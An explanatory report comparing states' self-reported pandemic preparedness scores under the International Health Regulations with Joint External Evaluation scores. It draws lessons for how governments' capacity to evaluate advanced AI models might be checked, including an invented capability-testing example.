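# Self-Reported and Externally Assessed State Capacity: What Pandemic Preparedness Reviews Show About International AI Evaluation

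## What do the health rules ask of states, and what is AI evaluation?

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are binding rules that require nearly every state to be able to detect, report and respond to health threats that may cross borders. States report every year on how well they can do this. Since 2016, many have also invited foreign experts to assess them, and the experts' scores have usually been lower than the states' own.

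AI evaluation means testing an AI model or system to establish what it can do, how safely it behaves and what risks it carries. A small number of governments run institutes that do this, but governments have not yet agreed on how to check which of them can do it well. The health field has already faced that problem, and this report examines what its experience of checking states' claims about themselves shows about AI evaluation, where the checks are still being built. No published work seems to have applied the health reviews to AI evaluation, so the comparison is an inference and not a finding from either field.

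Health reviews assess a state's own services, such as its laboratories and emergency teams, while AI evaluation mostly examines the products of private firms, which are based in a few countries. This difference limits the comparison between the two.

### The health rules and the states they bind

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, administers the International Health Regulations (IHR). The rules began as the International Sanitary Regulations of 1951 and took their present name in 1969. After SARS, a new respiratory disease, spread across borders in 2003, states rewrote the rules and adopted the new text in 2005. It entered into force in June 2007 and covers all kinds of hazards, including chemical and radiological ones, while the old rules covered only a short list of diseases.

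WHO regulations take effect for every member state that does not object before a fixed date. WHO's overview page *International Health Regulations* gives 196 as the number of states bound by the International Health Regulations (IHR), including all 194 that it lists as WHO members. WHO's 2026 report on the IHR puts the number at 197, as Ramakrishnan noted in *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO’s Work in Health Emergencies* (2026). Amendments that took effect on 19 September 2025 apply to 182 states, and eleven states rejected them. The duties that matter here predate the amendments and apply whether or not a state is bound by them.

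The position of the United States is less clear. It completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), a statement from the US public health agency. But Verdragenbank's *International Health Regulations (2005)*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, still listed the country as a party in August 2026, with no date of termination. The United States had also qualified its acceptance of the rules from the beginning. Where individual American states have the power to build a capacity, the federal government promised only to notify them of the duty "with a favorable recommendation". Iran objected that this was a way of evading the obligation.

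### What a state must be able to do

The IHR require every state to have minimum core capacities, which WHO describes as the ability to prevent, detect, assess, report and respond to public health risks. Articles 5 and 13 and Annex 1 provide the legal basis. *Failure of core capacities under the WHO International Health Regulations*, a legal analysis prompted by the Covid-19 pandemic, counts some of these duties among the most innovative parts of the 2005 text. In the years around the first deadline, WHO grouped the capacities under eight headings: legislation, policy and financing; coordination; surveillance; response; preparedness; risk communication; staff; and laboratories.

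In practice the capacities depend on one another, and a state with an excellent laboratory can still miss an outbreak if a clinic has nobody to call. Suppose a district clinic notices several patients with an unusual fever and reports them. A laboratory identifies the cause, or knows where to send the samples. Officials compare the event with the criteria in Annex 2 of the IHR and, if it could become an international emergency, the national IHR focal point (an office that every state must name) notifies WHO. Meanwhile a team traces contacts, and somebody tells the public what to do.

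States had until June 2012, five years after the new rules took effect, to put the core capacities in place. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2015) reports that, of the 193 states to which that deadline applied, only 42 declared that they had met the requirements and 118 obtained a two-year extension, which leaves 33 in neither group. (Three other states joined later and had their own timetables.) By November 2014, after the extension had run out, 64 states said they met the standard, 81 had asked for two more years, and 48 had not told WHO what they intended to do.

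That month, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, an expert committee met in Geneva to advise WHO on the requests. It recommended a second extension for every state that had asked, without requiring a sound plan. States had cited lack of money and staff, long wars, political crises and natural disasters. Some wrote that mass vaccination campaigns were competing for the same resources. The committee added reasons that states were less likely to volunteer, including a mistaken belief that the IHR concerned only health ministries. It also criticised a preoccupation with extending the deadlines rather than building the capacities.

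States reported these figures themselves, and outsiders had not checked them. WHO's *International health regulations*, a page from its Eastern Mediterranean office, explains that from 2010 to 2017 WHO also collected states' accounts through a questionnaire to the national focal points. The committee warned that the information in states' self-assessments varied in quality and reliability. Self-reporting could also understate capacity, since the committee thought that some of the 48 states that did not report might well have met the requirements.

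It advised countries to move on from "exclusive self-assessment" and add peer review and voluntary evaluation with independent experts, in advice quoted by Fossouo, Mouiche and colleagues in *Assessing countries capacity for public health emergencies preparedness and response* (2020). Under State Party Self-Assessment Annual Reporting (SPAR), each state now scores its own core capacities every year, and 191 of the 197 parties reported in 2025, according to Ramakrishnan. In a voluntary Joint External Evaluation (JEE), outside experts and national officials agree on the scores together. WHO's *Joint external evaluation of the International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities* describes this process in Viet Nam, where the two groups spent a week on it in July 2025.

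### Testing an AI model

AI evaluation has no equivalent treaty, and the term covers many kinds of test. An invented but typical example shows how such a test works.

A government may want to know whether a new AI model could help criminals break into computer systems. Its testers build a small, isolated computer network, plant a security flaw in one machine and hide a code word behind it. They give the model a description of the task and a way to type commands. The model succeeds if it returns the code word, which shows that it broke in, and fails if it uses up its allowance of time or text first. The testers repeat the exercise many times, on puzzles from easy to very hard, and report the share that the model solved.

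Counting successes is simple, and most of the difficulty lies in deciding how to run the test and how far to trust the result. A model may behave differently when it gets the same task twice, so the result depends partly on chance. If a model's true success rate is 30%, ten attempts will produce between one and five successes more than nine times out of ten. A hundred attempts will produce between about 22 and 38 successes with similar likelihood. More precise estimates therefore take more computing power.

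A test may not show everything a model can do. Drawing out a model's abilities, for example with clearer instructions, better tools or a larger allowance, is called capability elicitation. A model that fails with clumsy instructions may succeed with good ones, so a low score can come from a weak model or from weak testers, and the score alone doesn't show which. Anyone who relies on another government's test results therefore has to consider how skilled the testers were.

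The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of the government bodies that do this work. Its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the first guidance document that a group of these bodies has completed together. The document covers the steps in the example: deciding what the test is for, choosing suitable tasks, keeping conditions and scoring rules consistent so that results are comparable, elicitation, and keeping logs that show what went wrong when a run fails. The logs matter because a crashed tool and a model that cannot do the task may both appear in the results as a failure.

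AI evaluation capacity is the staff, computing power, model access, test data, money and legal standing that a government needs to carry out tests like this one. The staff include engineers and specialists in the subject of the test, who in this example are people who know how real intruders work. Any customer can send questions to a commercial model over the internet, but only to the finished product with the firm's safeguards switched on. Testers who want to examine a model before its release, or without its safeguards, usually need the firm's cooperation. They may also need the legal standing to receive a firm's secrets or to handle dangerous information.

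Test data is a less obvious problem. If the puzzles and their solutions become public, they can end up in the next model's training text, and that model may then do well from memory. Some test material, such as questions about biological weapons, is also dangerous to publish. In one of three posts that accompanied the guidance, the Canadian institute argues for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding material of this kind. A government that wants to repeat the test then has to obtain the data privately or write its own.

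The other two posts cover problems that a government with a small budget would meet early. Singapore's institute discusses testing whole systems, meaning a model together with the software and setting in which people use it. A model that passes a general test may still give bad advice inside a clinic's booking service, for example, and testing for that requires realistic settings and representative data. The French institute writes about evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access and expertise. It recommends that they first establish which decision the test will inform and what result would change it, then start with light tests before moving to deeper ones. Even a country of France's standing has to ration its testing, which suggests that testing is expensive.

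### The institutes and their network

From here on, "AI safety institute" means a government body that tests advanced AI, whatever its official name. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute, the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the French one is the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security.

These bodies cooperate through a network that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), a notice from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, credits CAISI with founding the network. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The British government's announcement,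 *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, links the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and names the UK as coordinator. In February 2026 the members published a list of practices they agree on, and in July they completed the guidance document. They also test models together.

The Network has ten members: Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia in Asia and the Pacific; the United Kingdom, France and the European Union in Europe; the United States and Canada in North America; and Kenya in Africa. AISI gave this list in July 2026, and no member is known to have joined or left since. France belongs both in its own right and through the EU. Kenya is the only member that is not a high-income economy. China and India are not members.

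The Network is smaller and looser than the IHR. The IHR bind almost every state to maintain a set of minimum abilities and report every year. The Network's announcements describe shared science and common practice among governments that chose to take part, and each government brings its own aims. NIST, for instance, states that CAISI will use the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests".

### What corresponds to what

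The two fields use the word "evaluation" for different things. A Joint External Evaluation examines a state, while an AI evaluation examines a model and does not measure the government that ran the test. The counterpart of a health score would be a score for a government's AI evaluation capacity. In the earlier example, it would show whether a given government could run the break-in test itself, on a model of its choosing, with testers good enough to find out what the model can really do.

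A health ministry can show visitors its laboratories and order its clinics to report, because the services under review belong to the state or answer to it. The model in a break-in test, however, belongs to a company, often a foreign one. Some developers publish their models in full, and a government with enough computers and staff can test those as it likes. For other models, even a government with excellent staff may need the firm's consent to see anything beyond the public product. A state's capacity to test AI therefore depends partly on private firms, and a low score for it could reflect a foreign firm's refusal as much as neglect at home.

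## How does a state score its own preparedness, and how do outsiders score it?

States report each year under the International Health Regulations (IHR) to the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members. State Party Self-Assessment Annual Reporting (SPAR) replaced the earlier questionnaire in 2018. WHO revised the online form in 2021 in light of the Covid-19 pandemic.

A Joint External Evaluation (JEE) uses a five-level scale that closely resembles SPAR's, but the two results are not independent measurements. A JEE starts from scores the state has given itself and ends in a discussion with the state's own officials.

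### The yearly form

The national IHR focal point, or another officer the government designates, submits the SPAR report to WHO. On the form, the officer states whether one government official or officials from several sectors compiled the report, which sectors took part, and how they consulted one another, with "via e-mail" as one of the options. WHO therefore accepts a report written by one person, and a state that wants a more thorough process has to organise it. For its 2025 report, Angola held a two-day meeting in February 2026 at which representatives of various sectors validated the report, according to WHO's *Angola strengthens health security with advances in compliance with International Health Regulations* (2026).

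The current form, WHO's *State Party Self-Assessment Annual Reporting Tool* (2021), covers 15 capacities through 35 indicators. Laboratories have five indicators, while food safety, diseases that pass between animals and people, chemical events and radiation emergencies have one each. For each indicator, the officer chooses one of five briefly described levels and can add comments explaining the choice.

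A state may claim a level only if it fully meets the description of that level and of every level below it. In WHO's example, a country that fully meets levels 1, 3, 4 and 5 of an indicator but only part of level 2 must choose level 1. A country that meets only part of level 1 chooses no level, and WHO records a zero.

WHO then converts each level into a percentage by dividing it by five, so level 3 becomes 60%, and averages the percentages within each capacity. A state that chooses levels 3, 4 and 2 for the three coordination indicators gets 60%, 80% and 40%, so it scores 60% for coordination.

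Under this scoring, a state gets 20 points for level 1 even where level 1 means having nothing in place. In emergency planning, for example, level 1 means that a plan "is not available or under development". Moving up one level also adds more to a capacity's score when the capacity has fewer indicators. Moving up one level on one of the five laboratory indicators adds 4 points to the laboratory score, but doing so on the only food safety indicator adds 20 points to the food safety score.

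WHO reviews the submissions with its regional and country offices, compiles a report for the World Health Assembly and publishes the results online. It also uses them for its own indicator of emergency preparedness and for indicator 3.d.1 of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, according to WHO's *State Party Self-Assessment Annual Reporting Tool (SPAR)*. In its notes on that indicator, the UN (2024) describes the capacities as "self-assessed". The procedure does not include a visit to the state to check its answers, so governments' own ratings become part of an official international statistic.

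### One indicator, five levels

Coordination between sectors is a useful indicator to compare across the two assessments because WHO words it almost identically in both. Many outbreaks involve several ministries because a disease may start in poultry, spread through a market and reach a port. WHO wants states to have agreed ways for sectors to work together, which it calls mechanisms and which can be guidelines, procedures or plans.

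| Level | Coordination between sectors, in short | SPAR score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No mechanism, or one still under development; sectors cooperate ad hoc | 20 |
| 2 | Mechanism "developed but not disseminated"; cooperation still ad hoc | 40 |
| 3 | Mechanism in place, disseminated and in use at national level | 60 |
| 4 | Also in use at the intermediate level, such as provinces | 80 |
| 5 | In use at all levels, and "exercised, reviewed, evaluated and updated on a regular basis" | 100 |

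A hypothetical country has ten provinces. By decree, it has set up a committee of its health, agriculture, transport and environment ministries, which meets twice a year in the capital. The committee's secretary has written procedures for working together in an outbreak and sent them to the ministries and the provincial health offices. Two provinces have since held joint meetings.

The official who fills in the SPAR form knows about the decree, the procedures and the two meetings. She chooses level 4, worth 80 points, because the mechanism exists and provinces have begun to use it. Her choice is defensible because WHO's description does not specify how many provinces must take part, though a stricter colleague would choose level 3. A colleague from the agriculture ministry might add that the provincial vets never received the procedures, but only if somebody consulted him.

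Other indicators leave less room for judgement. For laboratory testing, level 2 requires tests that detect antibodies or parts of a germ. Level 3 adds growing bacteria in culture, tests that copy and detect a germ's genetic material, and access to sequencing (reading the full genetic code). An official can check whether a laboratory did these things last month. Even so, the scale needs a rule for tests done elsewhere, and WHO counts those that a country can obtain by sending samples to a designated laboratory abroad. This suggests that a scale for AI evaluation capacity would need a similar rule on whether a test that a government runs on another institute's computers counts as the government's own capacity.

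### Why WHO brought in outsiders

Nobody had to check states' answers to the questionnaire that SPAR replaced, but the Ebola epidemic in West Africa gave outsiders a reason to do so. In March 2015, as the disease threatened to spread to other countries, WHO's regional offices sent missions to assess whether states could prevent, detect and handle an imported case. *Joint External Evaluation* (Bell, Tappero and colleagues, 2017) compares the findings in WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, which stretches from Morocco to Pakistan, with those states' own reports.

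In their annual reports, 84% of the countries reported having public health contingency plans for points of entry, such as airports and ports, but the missions found such plans in only 30%. All the countries reported having a committee that brought the relevant sectors together for the IHR, but the missions found one in only 25%.

These figures need some caution because the missions used a checklist for Ebola, while the yearly questionnaire covered hazards of every kind. A country could have a general plan for its airports and still fail an Ebola check. Bell and colleagues treat the results as a proxy for a country's ability to manage one particular outbreak. The region also has only about twenty countries, so a few cases can change the percentages a lot. But the difference in hazards doesn't easily explain the result on committees, because whether a country has such a committee doesn't depend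 on the disease. Perhaps the missions refused to count committees that existed only on paper. If so, the states and the missions disagreed about what it means to have one.

By then the committee that advised WHO on the deadline extensions had recommended peer review and external evaluation, and its report went to the World Health Assembly in 2015. It proposed evaluations by "a combination of domestic and independent experts" and did not want inspectors to replace a state's own officials. A later committee, which reviewed the response to Ebola, repeated the call for external assessment.

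WHO developed the new review with partners, including the US public health agency, CDC. CDC had led work on a tool to measure countries' progress for the Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership of 26 countries and several international organisations that began at the US health department in February 2014. The tool marked each of 11 technical areas red, yellow or green, and Georgia, Peru, Portugal, Uganda, Ukraine and the United Kingdom volunteered to try it in 2015. In January 2016 WHO met CDC and other partners in Cairo to merge the tool with WHO's own monitoring, and the JEE tool followed in February. Mainland Tanzania held the first evaluation that month, according to *Implementing Joint External Evaluations of the International Health Regulations (2005) capacities*, a study of the African region.

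Legge (2025), in *Accountability of Member States for Achieving the IHR Core Capacities*, objects to this history, arguing that the Agenda developed outside the World Health Assembly's control and then pressed WHO towards compulsory inspections, while rich countries escaped scrutiny for their own contribution to global health risks. The JEE is still voluntary, and two of the six pilot countries were wealthy. But Razavi, Collins and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities*, noted that most JEEs had taken place in low- and middle-income countries and that few high-income countries had taken part.

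### From the request to the mission

A government that wants a JEE sends WHO a request. WHO can also suggest one, for instance after a serious outbreak or in response to the country's annual reports. WHO's *Country Implementation Guide* (2017), which countries still use with the current edition of the tool, allows at least three months between the request and the visit. The government appoints a contact person and holds a two- or three-day workshop, often with 50 or more participants from different ministries.

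Officials then score their own country in all 19 technical areas of the JEE tool and collect laws, plans and earlier assessments as evidence. This can take longer than the three months. Cameroon spent six months on it before its evaluation in September 2017, according to Fossouo and colleagues. Forty-five national experts did the work, and the country held four consultative meetings to prepare and validate the scores. The government sends the completed self-evaluation to WHO, which passes it to the visiting team.

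WHO chooses the team from a list of experts, which had about 400 names by 2017. WHO's *Roster of Experts Process and Overview* (2017) calls for eight to twelve people, with no more than two from any one country or organisation and at least a fifth from the governments of other countries. Team members may not work for the host government or plan to work in the country. The rules also exclude staff of local donor agencies that help build the capacities under review. The host sees the proposed list and may ask WHO to replace someone, but may not name the replacement, and WHO has the final word. These rules limit the host's influence on the result more than any later part of the process does.

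Papua New Guinea held its first Joint External Evaluation (JEE) in August 2026. According to WHO's *Many hands, one goal* (2026), the visitors came from WHO, the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, the Asian Development Bank, and public bodies in Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Tonga. It was the 196th JEE since 2016, and 130 WHO member states have now hosted at least one.

A mission usually lasts five days, with four days of discussion and one of site visits. The edition now in use has 56 indicators, or about 14 for each day of discussion. The host prepares the agenda and the list of possible sites together with WHO or the team leader. Visitors see some laboratories, clinics or border posts, but they learn mostly from documents and conversations with the officials who wrote the self-evaluation.

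### How a visiting team settles a score

WHO's *Joint External Evaluation Tool* (2022) uses a scale from 1, "no capacity", to 5, "sustainable capacity". At level 3 a capacity is in place, but the country has not secured it for the future. Level 4 requires secure funding for a few years. By WHO's general definition, a country reaches level 5 only if it also helps at least one other country build the same capacity. As in SPAR, a state must meet every requirement of one level before it can claim the next. The visiting team works from a list of questions for each technical area and asks for documents such as laws, budgets and written procedures.

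A national official first presents the state's self-evaluation for a technical area. The expert leading the discussion asks the official to propose a score and explain the evidence for it. Others in the room then comment, and the foreign experts may recommend a different score. When the group seems to agree, the lead expert proposes a final score, which must be a whole number, and asks whether anyone objects. If someone does, the discussion continues. Where human and animal health services are at different levels, the lower score counts.

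The leader of the visiting team decides a score only if the team and the country cannot agree on one, and the report then records the decision and each side's reasons. WHO stresses that a JEE is "not an audit or an inspection" and assumes that countries that volunteer want an accurate result.

In the invented country with ten provinces, the officials propose level 4 for coordination. Using the tool's questions, the lead expert asks whether written procedures exist, whether the officials can give examples of ministries working together on a real event, and whether anybody tests the arrangements regularly. The officials produce the decree, the procedures and minutes from the committee in the capital, which together support level 3. For the provinces, they have records of two meetings. During the site visits, some of the team travel to a third province, where the veterinary officer has never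 seen the procedures.

The experts recommend level 3. The officials may answer that the other eight provinces have had no outbreak to coordinate, but suppose they accept the recommendation. The JEE score is then 3, or 60 on the SPAR scale, which is 20 points below the 80 that the state gave itself. If the visitors had also learned that the ministries in the capital never received the procedures, they would have had to recommend level 2, and the gap would have been 40 points. If they had visited one of the two active provinces, there might have been no gap. All three results could occur even if everyone involved were honest.

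Teams can also interpret the tool differently. Bell and colleagues report that WHO and its partners reviewed the missions after the first ten evaluations. They then trained team leaders, prepared an online course for other members and wrote a guide to passages that had caused confusion. These steps probably made scores more consistent between countries, but Bell and colleagues give no figures for how often two teams would reach the same score on the same evidence.

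The team and the officials also agree on three to five priority actions for each technical area, about 60 or more in all. In the example, one action might be to send the procedures to every provincial office, and another to hold a joint exercise in each province. The team presents the scores and actions to senior politicians on the last day.

A draft report usually follows within two weeks, and WHO publishes the final version once the government has approved it. Publication can take months. Tonga's mission ended in early May 2024, and WHO published the report in January 2025. Nepal's mission ended in December 2022, and WHO's *Joint external evaluation of IHR core capacities of Nepal* (2023) came out the following May. The government then uses the findings to write a national action plan. WHO advises countries to repeat the exercise every four to five years, and Laos had completed a second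 JEE by late 2025.

### How far the two scores can check each other

WHO suggests that a JEE can be used to validate a state's SPAR results, so the two tools should measure the same things. Razavi and colleagues compared the 2018 editions and found a match in the JEE tool for 23 of the 24 SPAR indicators. They rated 13 of these as direct matches. For the other ten, the JEE tool was more detailed, so a state could sometimes reach a given level more easily on the SPAR form. For example, one SPAR indicator on emergency communication corresponded to five in the JEE tool, including one on how authorities deal with misinformation. Some JEE indicators, such as those on vaccination and drug-resistant infections, had no SPAR counterpart.

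Both tools have changed since then. The JEE tool came out in 2016, 2018 and 2022, each time with 19 technical areas. The 2022 edition raised the number of indicators from 49 to 56, according to WHO's *Joint external evaluation tool*, and made financing a separate technical area. SPAR went from 24 indicators to 35 in 2021, and WHO warns that this limits comparison with earlier years. A country's SPAR score may have dropped between 2020 and 2021 only because the questions were harder. Some SPAR and JEE indicators are now worded much more alike, as in the coordination example, where the descriptions are almost identical. A sound comparison of SPAR and JEE scores still requires matching indicators from the same year.

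Even if the SPAR and the JEE used identical wording, their scores might not be independent, because the same ministry, and sometimes the same people, may prepare both the SPAR report and the self-evaluation for the JEE. During the JEE mission week, the country's officials propose each score before the visitors do, and they take part in the decision. Bell and colleagues, most of whom worked for the agencies that created the JEE, call it an independent assessment, but they also explain that the visitors and their hosts develop the scores jointly, so the term fits the team members better than the scores.

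In Cameroon's evaluation, the discussion left the country's own score unchanged on 35 of 48 indicators, lowered it on 11 and raised it on two, according to Fossouo and colleagues, several of whom took part. They take the close match as a sign of careful preparation by a broad national team, and contrast it with Uganda, where the scores differed on about half the indicators. That explanation is plausible, but the scores could also match because the external evaluators deferred to their hosts, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

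These counts also compare two stages of a single JEE, not a JEE with a SPAR report. Officials who expect visitors to ask for documents may score their country more strictly than they would on the yearly SPAR form. Scores could therefore change little during the mission week even if the JEE result differs greatly from the SPAR score for the same year.

The cooperative method has advantages. National officials know where the documents are and which offices do the work, and Bell and colleagues point out that visitors may fail to recognise a capacity if the self-evaluation lacks detail. Governments might also be less willing to invite a team that came to inspect them. But the method lets the state's own opinion influence the result from the start. Agreement between a SPAR score and a JEE score is weak evidence that either is right, because the same officials may have helped produce both. A JEE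 score well below the state's own is more informative, because the state's officials have usually accepted it.

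## How far apart are the two sets of scores, and do weaker states inflate theirs?

When Joint External Evaluations (JEEs) began in 2016, states scored themselves, on average, about 20 points higher on a 100-point scale than the JEEs scored them. By 2022 and 2023 the gap had shrunk to about 6 points. The poorest states have not had the widest gaps. A large part of the early gap probably came from the questionnaire states had to fill in then. It is harder to tell how much of the rest came from wishful or dishonest reporting, because most research compares the two sets of scores with each other and not with what states can actually do.

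### Calculating the gap

The score gap is a state's self-given score minus its external score on the same matter in the same year. Researchers first multiply the JEE level by 20 to put it on the same scale as State Party Self-Assessment Annual Reporting (SPAR):

score gap = SPAR score − (JEE level × 20)

The invented country with ten provinces chose level 4 for coordination and received level 3 in its JEE, so the gap is 80 − 60 = 20 points, or one full level. A negative gap would mean that the state rated itself lower than the JEE did.

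Researchers usually report an average gap across many indicators and states, which can hide disagreement. Suppose the same country rated its laboratories at level 3 and the JEE rated them at level 4. The laboratory gap is −20 points and the coordination gap is 20 points, so the average is zero even though the two assessments disagree on both indicators.

The scale also gives weak states much more room than strong ones to inflate their scores. A state that deserves level 4 can add at most 20 points, while one that deserves level 1 can add up to 80.

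### Twenty points, then almost none, then eight

Tsai and Katz (2018), in *Measuring Global Health Security*, compared self-reported and external scores from the same year in 32 countries. The external scores were consistently 1 to 1.5 points lower than the self-reported ones on the five-point scale, or 20 to 30 points lower out of 100. States were still reporting through the old questionnaire at the time. The gap was consistent with the results of the 2015 Ebola missions, which had found far fewer plans and committees than states reported.

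A year later the gap seemed to have vanished. Kandel, Chungong and Mahjour (2019), in *Improvement in annual reporting of self-assessments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, found an average gap of 18 points in 2017 and of half a point in 2018, the first year of SPAR. In 2017 states overrated themselves on all 13 capacities, by 9 points for airports, ports and border crossings and by 30 for emergency response. In 2018 the gaps ranged from an underrating of 5 points for diseases that pass between animals and people to an overrating of 6 points for preparedness.

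Almost all of this change came from the states' own scores, which fell from an average of 75 to 53, while the average JEE score fell only from 56 to 53. Kandel and his co-authors, who all worked for WHO, do not say how many countries they compared, and the countries that held a JEE in 2018 may have differed from those that held one in 2017. Even so, a fall of 22 points in one year is too large to reflect a real loss of capacity.

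They also report that the correlation between the two sets of scores rose from 0.59 to 0.87. A correlation measures whether states that score high on one assessment also score high on the other, with a maximum of 1. It does not measure inflation that all states share. If every state's self-reported score were 20 points above its JEE score, the correlation would still be 1.

Stone, Weg and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of Alignment Between WHO Joint External Evaluation and State Party Self-Assessment*, studied nearly the same period and were less satisfied. They wanted to know whether the US Department of Defense could rely on the scores when it helps partner countries build health capacities. Using data from 2018 and 2019, they tried three ways of converting one scale into the other and ran paired t tests, which check whether the average difference between two scores for the same countries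 is larger than expected by chance. The scores did not align under any of the three conversions. One reason they gave was that the two tools define many capacities differently.

The results can be reconciled because Kandel and colleagues averaged across all capacities, so gaps in opposite directions cancelled out, while Stone and colleagues tested related capacities separately and included a second year. The half-point gap is the most favourable result in this literature and comes from a single year.

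### The largest comparison

*Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) covers every case from 2016 to 2023 in which a state completed both assessments in the same calendar year, a total of 108 cases from 93 states. Experts at WHO headquarters judged which indicators in the two tools measured the same thing, which gave 1,445 pairs of scores. Scores from one state tend to resemble each other, so the paper uses a statistical model that does not treat all the pairs as independent.

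Over the whole period, states' self-reported scores were 13.2 points higher than their JEE scores. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fits the data reasonably well, was 10.3 to 16.0. The gap narrowed over time.

| Period | Self-assessment form | JEEs | Matched indicators | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to January 2018 | Questionnaire | 52 | 11 | 20 points |
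| February 2018 to December 2020 | SPAR, 2018 edition | 31 | 9 | 8 points |
| January 2021 to June 2022 | SPAR, 2021 edition | 3 | 10 | Slightly wider |
| July 2022 to December 2023 | SPAR, 2021 edition | 22 | 28 | 6 points |

The three cases from 2021 and early 2022, when the pandemic stopped most missions, are too few to draw conclusions from. The gap narrows across the other rows, and new indicators cannot explain all of that change. The rows compare different sets of indicators, and WHO may have added easier ones, but nine indicators kept the same definition throughout. Seven of those nine had a statistically significant gap at the beginning and only one did at the end.

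In the most recent period, 25 of the 28 matched indicators showed no significant gap. The exceptions were programmes to prevent infections in health care, surveillance of such infections, and the work of the national office that deals with WHO. Bishowkarma and colleagues read this as close agreement, but a test on 22 JEEs can easily miss a moderate gap. If gaps vary between states by about one level, or 20 points, an average from 22 states is uncertain by about 8 points in either direction. A real gap of 6 points on an indicator would then usually not be statistically significant, and 6 points was the average gap across all the indicators in that period.

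All the authors work for WHO, which designs both tools, and they conclude that WHO's revisions have brought the two closer together. Kandel and Chungong also co-wrote the 2019 study. The underlying scores come from WHO's public platforms, and the authors report results unfavorable to the tools, including a gap that widened in Europe in the latest editions. Their employment by WHO is therefore a reason for more caution about their interpretation than about their numbers. An outside team might, however, have matched the indicators differently.

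They also found that the two scores differed most for states whose average across both was between 40 and 80, and agreed better below 40 and above 80. They interpret the agreement at the bottom as confirmation that these states have real gaps in capacity and need support. Both assessments do put those states low, but their agreement is only weak evidence that weak states score themselves honestly. Because states are grouped by the average of the two scores, a weak state that inflates its own score a lot moves out of the low group.

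South Sudan scored level 1 on 30 of 48 indicators in its 2017 JEE, with an average of 1.5, or 30 points (Guyo, Berta and colleagues, 2022, *Joint external evaluation of the international health regulations (2005) capacity*). If it had claimed level 4 on everything, its gap would have been 50 points, but its two scores would have averaged 55, putting it in the middle group. Since a JEE score cannot be lower than 20, a state whose two scores average less than 40 cannot have a gap of 40 points or more. Grouping states by the average of their two scores therefore produces some of the agreement at both ends of the scale.

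### Do the weaker states inflate more?

To test whether weaker states inflate their scores, researchers have to sort states by something other than those scores, such as income. Tsai and Turbat (2020), in *Is countries' transparency associated with gaps between countries' self and external evaluations*, found that the gap between the two sets of scores was narrower in poorer states. Many people would expect it to be wider, since poorer states have fewer staff to gather the evidence and more to gain from impressing donors.

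They compared states' answers to the questionnaire with the results of 74 published JEEs and divided the states by whether their gap was above or below average. They then examined whether two characteristics made a wide gap more likely. One was the state's place on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines life expectancy, education and income. The other was its civil liberties rating from the American organisation Freedom House, which they used as a measure of transparency.

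The odds of a wide gap were 3.18 times as high in more developed countries (confidence interval 1.71 to 5.93). If a less developed country had a one-in-three chance of a wide gap, a more developed one would have about a 61% chance. Tsai and Turbat suggest that richer countries have more of their own experts, who may disagree with the visiting assessors about the standard, while in the poorest countries both sides can see that little is in place.

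Civil liberties made no clear difference after adjustment for development. The odds ratio was 0.69, but the interval ran from 0.30 to 1.57, so the data are consistent with a lower risk of a wide gap, a higher risk or no difference. Tsai and Turbat had expected states with more freedom to report more accurately, because journalists and citizens could contradict a false score. Without the adjustment, free countries were more common in the group with wide gaps.

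Their study has two weaknesses. Some states' self-reported scores are from 2016, but the JEE may have taken place up to two years later, and the states' capacity may have changed in between. The study also covers only the questionnaire years. The study by Bishowkarma and colleagues avoids both problems, and its results by income look different.

| Income group | Average gap | 95% confidence interval | Share of cases from 2016–2017 |
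|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11.5 | 5.6 to 17.4 | 58% |
| Lower-middle | 16.9 | 12.1 to 21.6 | About half |
| Upper-middle | 15.0 | 8.2 to 21.8 | 33% |
| High | 11.0 | 4.4 to 17.6 | 68% |

Here high-income and low-income states have almost the same gap, and the middle groups have wider ones. All four intervals overlap, so the differences between the groups could be due to chance. The groups include only 95 of the 108 cases.

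The dates of the assessments complicate the comparison further, because gaps were much wider in 2016 and 2017 and the groups differ in how many of their cases come from those years. If the gap depended only on the date, at 20 points for the early cases and about 7 for the later ones, the high-income group would average roughly 16 points and the upper-middle group roughly 11. Their actual averages were 11.0 and 15.0. Allowing for dates therefore makes the middle groups stand out more, and leaves the low-income group below the roughly 15 points that its dates would predict.

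Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *An ecological study on the association between International Health Regulations*, also compared the two sets of scores, using SPAR scores from 2019 and JEE scores from 2016 to 2019 for 96 countries. The correlation was 0.92, and the JEE scores were lower overall. The gaps can be calculated from the paper's averages for each income group. High-income states averaged 87 points on SPAR and 4.02 on the JEE scale, or 80 points, a gap of 6. The gap was 7 points for upper-middle-income states, 3 for lower-middle-income states and 4 for low-income states.

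These gaps are less reliable than those in the table, because they compare whole assessments rather than matching indicators, and because the JEE could be three years older than the SPAR report. A state that improved after its JEE would show a wider gap without having overstated anything. This would widen the gaps of poor states that received help after a JEE, yet their gaps are still small.

Low-income states had more room to inflate their scores than high-income states, but their self-reported average exceeded their JEE average by less. It was 4 points higher, when it could have been 59 points higher before reaching the maximum of 100. The self-reported average for high-income states was 6 points higher, out of a possible 20. If poor governments usually claimed as much as they could get away with, their self-reported scores would be much further above their JEE scores.

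The African region, which accounted for 56 of the 108 cases in the 2026 study and includes many of the poorest states, had an average gap of 11.1 points, below the global average of 13.2. South-East Asia had the widest gap, 22.9 points, but it had only ten cases, seven of them from the questionnaire years.

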